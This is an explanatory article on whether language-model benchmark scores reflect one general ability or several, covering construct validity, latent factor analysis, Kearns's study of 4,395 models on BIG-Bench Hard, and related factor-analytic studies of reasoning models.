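If the same models do best at arithmetic, logic and planning, one good test would rank models about as well as eleven. Models that score well on one benchmark do tend to score well on others. The research organisation Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks by rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Both figures are partly due to differences in release date, since models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test.

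### Construct validity

Categories such as "planning" are meant to measure abilities that nobody can observe directly, which psychologists call constructs. A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the construct it is meant to measure. Tests of the same construct should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other constructs (discriminant validity). If planning is a separate ability, models that do well on Blocksworld should also do well on Trip Plan, and scores on those two tests should correlate more strongly than scores on Blocksworld and GSM8K.

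Epoch AI's categories easily meet the first condition but only narrowly meet the second. Nobody can check either condition for Sys2Bench's logic category, because it contains only one task.

Two tests in a category may also agree only because both reflect general ability. *Partial* correlation removes that part. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) uses it to separate common-sense skill from general capability. Suppose two common-sense tests correlate at 0.80 with each other and at 0.85 with a measure of general capability. The partial correlation is

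(0.80 − 0.85²) ÷ (1 − 0.85²) = 0.28

Most of the apparent agreement about common sense would then be agreement about which models are better overall.

### Latent factor models

A latent factor is an unobserved ability that researchers infer from how scores on many tasks rise and fall together. The basic equation is

x = Lf + e

For one language model, *x* is the list of its scores on all the tasks, and *f* is a shorter list of its abilities, called factors. *L* is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each task depends on each factor. *e* is the part of the scores that the factors don't explain, such as the effect of a confusing answer format on one task. Researchers observe only *x* and estimate the rest by finding the values that best reproduce the correlations between tasks across many models.

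In the simplest case, there is one factor and each task's scores are standardised (shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1). The correlation between two tasks is then the product of their loadings. If three tasks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, their correlations are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. The square of a loading is the share of that task's variance that the factor explains, here 81, 64 and 36 percent. More factors are needed when some tasks correlate more strongly than the products of their loadings.

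With several factors, the data do not determine a unique answer. For any invertible matrix *R*,

Lf = (LR)(R<sup>−1</sup>f)

so a different set of loadings and abilities predicts exactly the same scores. Analysts choose among these solutions by a rule, usually one that makes each task depend mainly on one factor. Two analyses can therefore describe the same data as one large factor plus small ones, or as several factors that correlate with each other.

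### 4,395 models on BIG-Bench Hard

Kearns applied factor models to BIG-Bench Hard in a master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, and covered 4,395 models and 19 subtasks.

The mean rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. The highest was 0.93, between two tasks that both involve looking up attributes in a list (of penguins and of coloured objects). The lowest was 0.11, between judging statements about sport and working out who is lying. Kearns then fitted a curve to each subtask to predict the score from the model's number of parameters, and correlated the residuals. The mean correlation fell to 0.48, so model size accounts for some of the agreement between subtasks, but much of it remains among models of equal size.

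Kearns chose the number of factors with parallel analysis, which keeps only factors stronger than those found in random data of the same shape. It kept five, of which at most three mattered much. The table shows how the largest factors divided the communal variance, the part of the variance that the factors explain.

| Scores | Model size included | Share of communal variance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | No | 72% and 16% |
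| Transformed accuracy | No | 41%, 37% and 14% |
| Transformed accuracy | Yes | 41%, 36% and 14% |

The transformation replaces an accuracy *a* with a quantity based on ln[(a − c) ÷ (1 − a)], where *c* is the score from guessing. Accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, and the transformation accounts for this. On a task where guessing scores 20 percent, a rise from 85 to 95 percent counts about 2.4 times as much as a rise from 50 to 60 percent.

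The dominant factor in the first row splits up mainly because of the new scale. In the middle row, it had already split once the scores were on that scale, before size was added to the statistical model. This undermines Kearns's conclusion that the factor is a stand-in for model size and that including size shows it to be illusory. The three factors in the last row also still track size. Including size improved two measures that weigh fit against complexity, but the ordinary measures of fit were slightly better without it.

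The three factors differ in the size at which models begin to improve:

| Factor | When it rises | Subtasks that depend on it most |
|---|---|---|
| First | In small models | Counting objects, reading a table, dates, Boolean expressions, film recommendations |
| Second | In larger models | Sarcasm, humorous edits of names, causal judgement and, less strongly, logical deduction and formal fallacies |
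| Third | Mostly in the largest models | Working out a schedule, tracking objects as people swap them |

Kearns interprets the first as simple parsing and enumeration, the second as reasoning and semantic intuition, and the third as multi-step tracking. They could also be levels of difficulty. Scores on two tasks that only the largest models can solve will correlate whatever the tasks' content, because the same models do well on both.

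A useful set of factors should also predict scores on tasks outside the analysis. Kearns left out one subtask at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used them to predict the top fifth of scores on the omitted subtask. Kearns compared this approach with a method by Ruan and colleagues (2024) that uses principal components, which are weighted sums of scores that capture as much variance as possible. That method makes no allowance for the error term *e*. The average squared error was 1.16 for Kearns's model, 1.47 for principal components, and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone.

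The gain over principal components was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70 percent of it came from the subtask on schedules.

### General ability, several abilities or size

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, support the idea of a general ability. They analysed 591 language models on 12 tests and found a general factor with an average loading of 0.81, which explained 65.6 percent of the variance. A statistical model with only that factor did not fit well, so they had to add a weaker factor for knowledge, reading and writing.

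Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, instead found three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Their analysis covered only 29 models, and the three-factor solution fitted poorly by the usual standards. The factors were also not very distinct. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

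Part of this disagreement comes from the rules for counting factors. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, analysed 60 models on 44 benchmarks and reported eight factors. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, points out that they used a looser rule than parallel analysis. The difference between a study that reports eight abilities and one that reports a single ability may therefore come more from the counting rule than from the models.

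Kearns interprets the general factor as a proxy for model size, but the factor could still reflect general ability. Developers choose a model's size, and a larger model could gain general ability as a result. The two interpretations would coincide if size fully determined the factor, but size explained a little under half of the variation in Kearns's data.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) separated the two more directly, using individual answers from over 4,000 models on all six of the leaderboard's benchmarks. In its statistical model, each question depends on a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark. The general factor rose strongly with model size, and this relationship was almost the same whoever had submitted the model. Most benchmark-specific factors barely changed with size. The exception was MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, on which larger models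 had an extra advantage. This evidence favours a real general ability that grows with size over a mere statistical stand-in for it.

### Analyses that include reasoning models

The leaderboard closed in March 2025, partly because its tests did not capture the new reasoning abilities. Later analyses that include reasoning models still find one large factor.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75 percent of the total variance. Zhu used a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, with 96 configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Parallel analysis again kept one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first explained 74.5 percent of the common variance,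 or 59.6 percent after an adjustment for release date. These figures are imprecise, since counting each underlying model once, which left 89 rows, raised the 74.5 to 90.2 percent.

Zhu also tested whether the benchmarks measure anything useful beyond the single factor. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid or agentic work, such as GDPval, which covers professional tasks, but these four did not form a factor of their own. Zhu then predicted each model's score on one of the four from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the 11 explained 77 percent of the variance in that score, and three factors explained 81 percent. This small improvement was clearly above chance with the best-fitting statistical methods, but with methods based on decision trees, the three factors did worse than the average. For the other eight benchmarks, the three factors again gave better predictions than the average.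 The leaderboard therefore seems to measure slightly more than one dimension, but the extra information does not seem specific to economic work.

Some of the remaining variation may reflect companies' priorities more than kinds of reasoning. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis of 39 benchmarks, the first component explained about half of the variance. A second, barely significant component combined strength at agentic tasks with weakness at vision and mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

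Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce nearly the same scores. If a company improved its models on one kind of task but not another, that would be weak evidence for the contingent world.

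Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor has been weakening since reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 percent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 percent among those released from September 2024 on. The later group has only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a change. Saturation could also explain the drop, because the remaining differences on a test such as GSM8K are mostly noise.

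Krakauer also removed the first component from 19 models' scores on five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. That mean is not evidence of specialisation, because removing a component to which five tests contribute about equally, as these did, forces the average remaining correlation to about −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25, regardless of the models. The pattern among the pairs is more informative. After the removal, scores on competition mathematics (MATH) tended to rise with scores on graduate-level science (GPQA), and scores on school mathematics (GSM8K) tended to rise with scores on programming.

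### Why techniques can still help on one task and hurt on another

A strong general factor is compatible with the Sys2Bench results, in which Tree of Thoughts helped GPT-4o on the Game of 24 and hurt it on ProntoQA. Factor analysis compares models with each other, while the Sys2Bench results compare one model with and without a technique. The invented accuracies below show how both findings can hold.

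| Model | Puzzles, one chain of thought | Puzzles, tree search | Deduction, one chain of thought | Deduction, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Medium | 20 | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| Large | 30 | 70 | 90 | 60 |
| *Average* | *20* | *50* | *70* | *40* |

Scores in the four columns correlate perfectly across models, so a single factor explains all the differences between models. But tree search raises puzzle scores by 20 to 40 points and lowers every model's deduction score by 30.

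Factor analysis usually starts by standardising each column, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its spread. This removes the effect of the technique, which lies in the averages (20 against 50 on the puzzles and 70 against 40 on deduction). Someone could choose a model from any one of the four columns, but would need both tasks to choose a technique.

The same thing happens with real models. Haznitrama and colleagues, who found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variance, also turned reasoning off in four models on a set of abstract pattern puzzles. Accuracy rose on the multiple-choice text version, but the effect was mixed when the models had to write their own answer or work from an image. Hardy and colleagues found a similar split from instruction tuning. Tuned models did much better on the part of the instruction-following test that general ability doesn't explain.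 They tended to do worse on the corresponding part of MuSR, a test of "soft" reasoning, although the MuSR effect was less stable.

Data preparation can also remove such effects. Epoch AI merged each model's reasoning settings and kept the best score, which is sensible for ranking models but hides any tasks on which a model did better with less reasoning.

To find out whether tasks fall into groups by how they respond to techniques, researchers would have to analyse the *changes* in score, with a row for each combination of model and technique. Sys2Bench tested two techniques besides chain of thought on all five ordinary models, which gives only ten rows for eleven tasks.

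### Whether "logical" or "algorithmic" matches a factor

None of the factors described so far matches either label. Kearns's analysis groups Boolean expressions with counting and film recommendations, and formal fallacies with sarcasm. Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor covered mathematics and inductive reasoning, but their two deductive tasks fell under comprehension, along with common sense and general knowledge. Krakauer's analysis divides mathematics between two groups.

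There is especially little evidence on algorithmic tasks. Kearns left out four of the original 23 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard because the leaderboard lacked complete results for them. Three of the four (closing brackets, multistep arithmetic and sorting words) are the subtasks closest to the algorithmic and arithmetic categories.

Hardy and colleagues also tested the labels by assigning questions to benchmarks at random and refitting their statistical models. The more flexible models still fitted well, so a question's benchmark explained only part of how the answers varied together. Progress on BIG-Bench Hard came from the general factor, with little specific to that benchmark, perhaps because it mixes so many kinds of problem.

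Newer suites with planned categories show a similar pattern. *PetriBench* (2026) tests reasoning about changing states, and model rankings in each of its four categories correlate strongly with Artificial Analysis's general index. The tasks differed more at the harder levels, which suggests that easy items can hide any distinct abilities.

Testing the Sys2Bench labels properly would require several tasks per category and far more than seven models, preferably released within a few months of each other. Researchers could then apply Zhu's prediction test to each category. For example, they could hide the scores on one planning task and check whether the other planning tasks predict them better than the average of the whole suite does. The Rubik's Cube task would have to be excluded because every model fails it, so its scores can't show which abilities it shares with other tasks.
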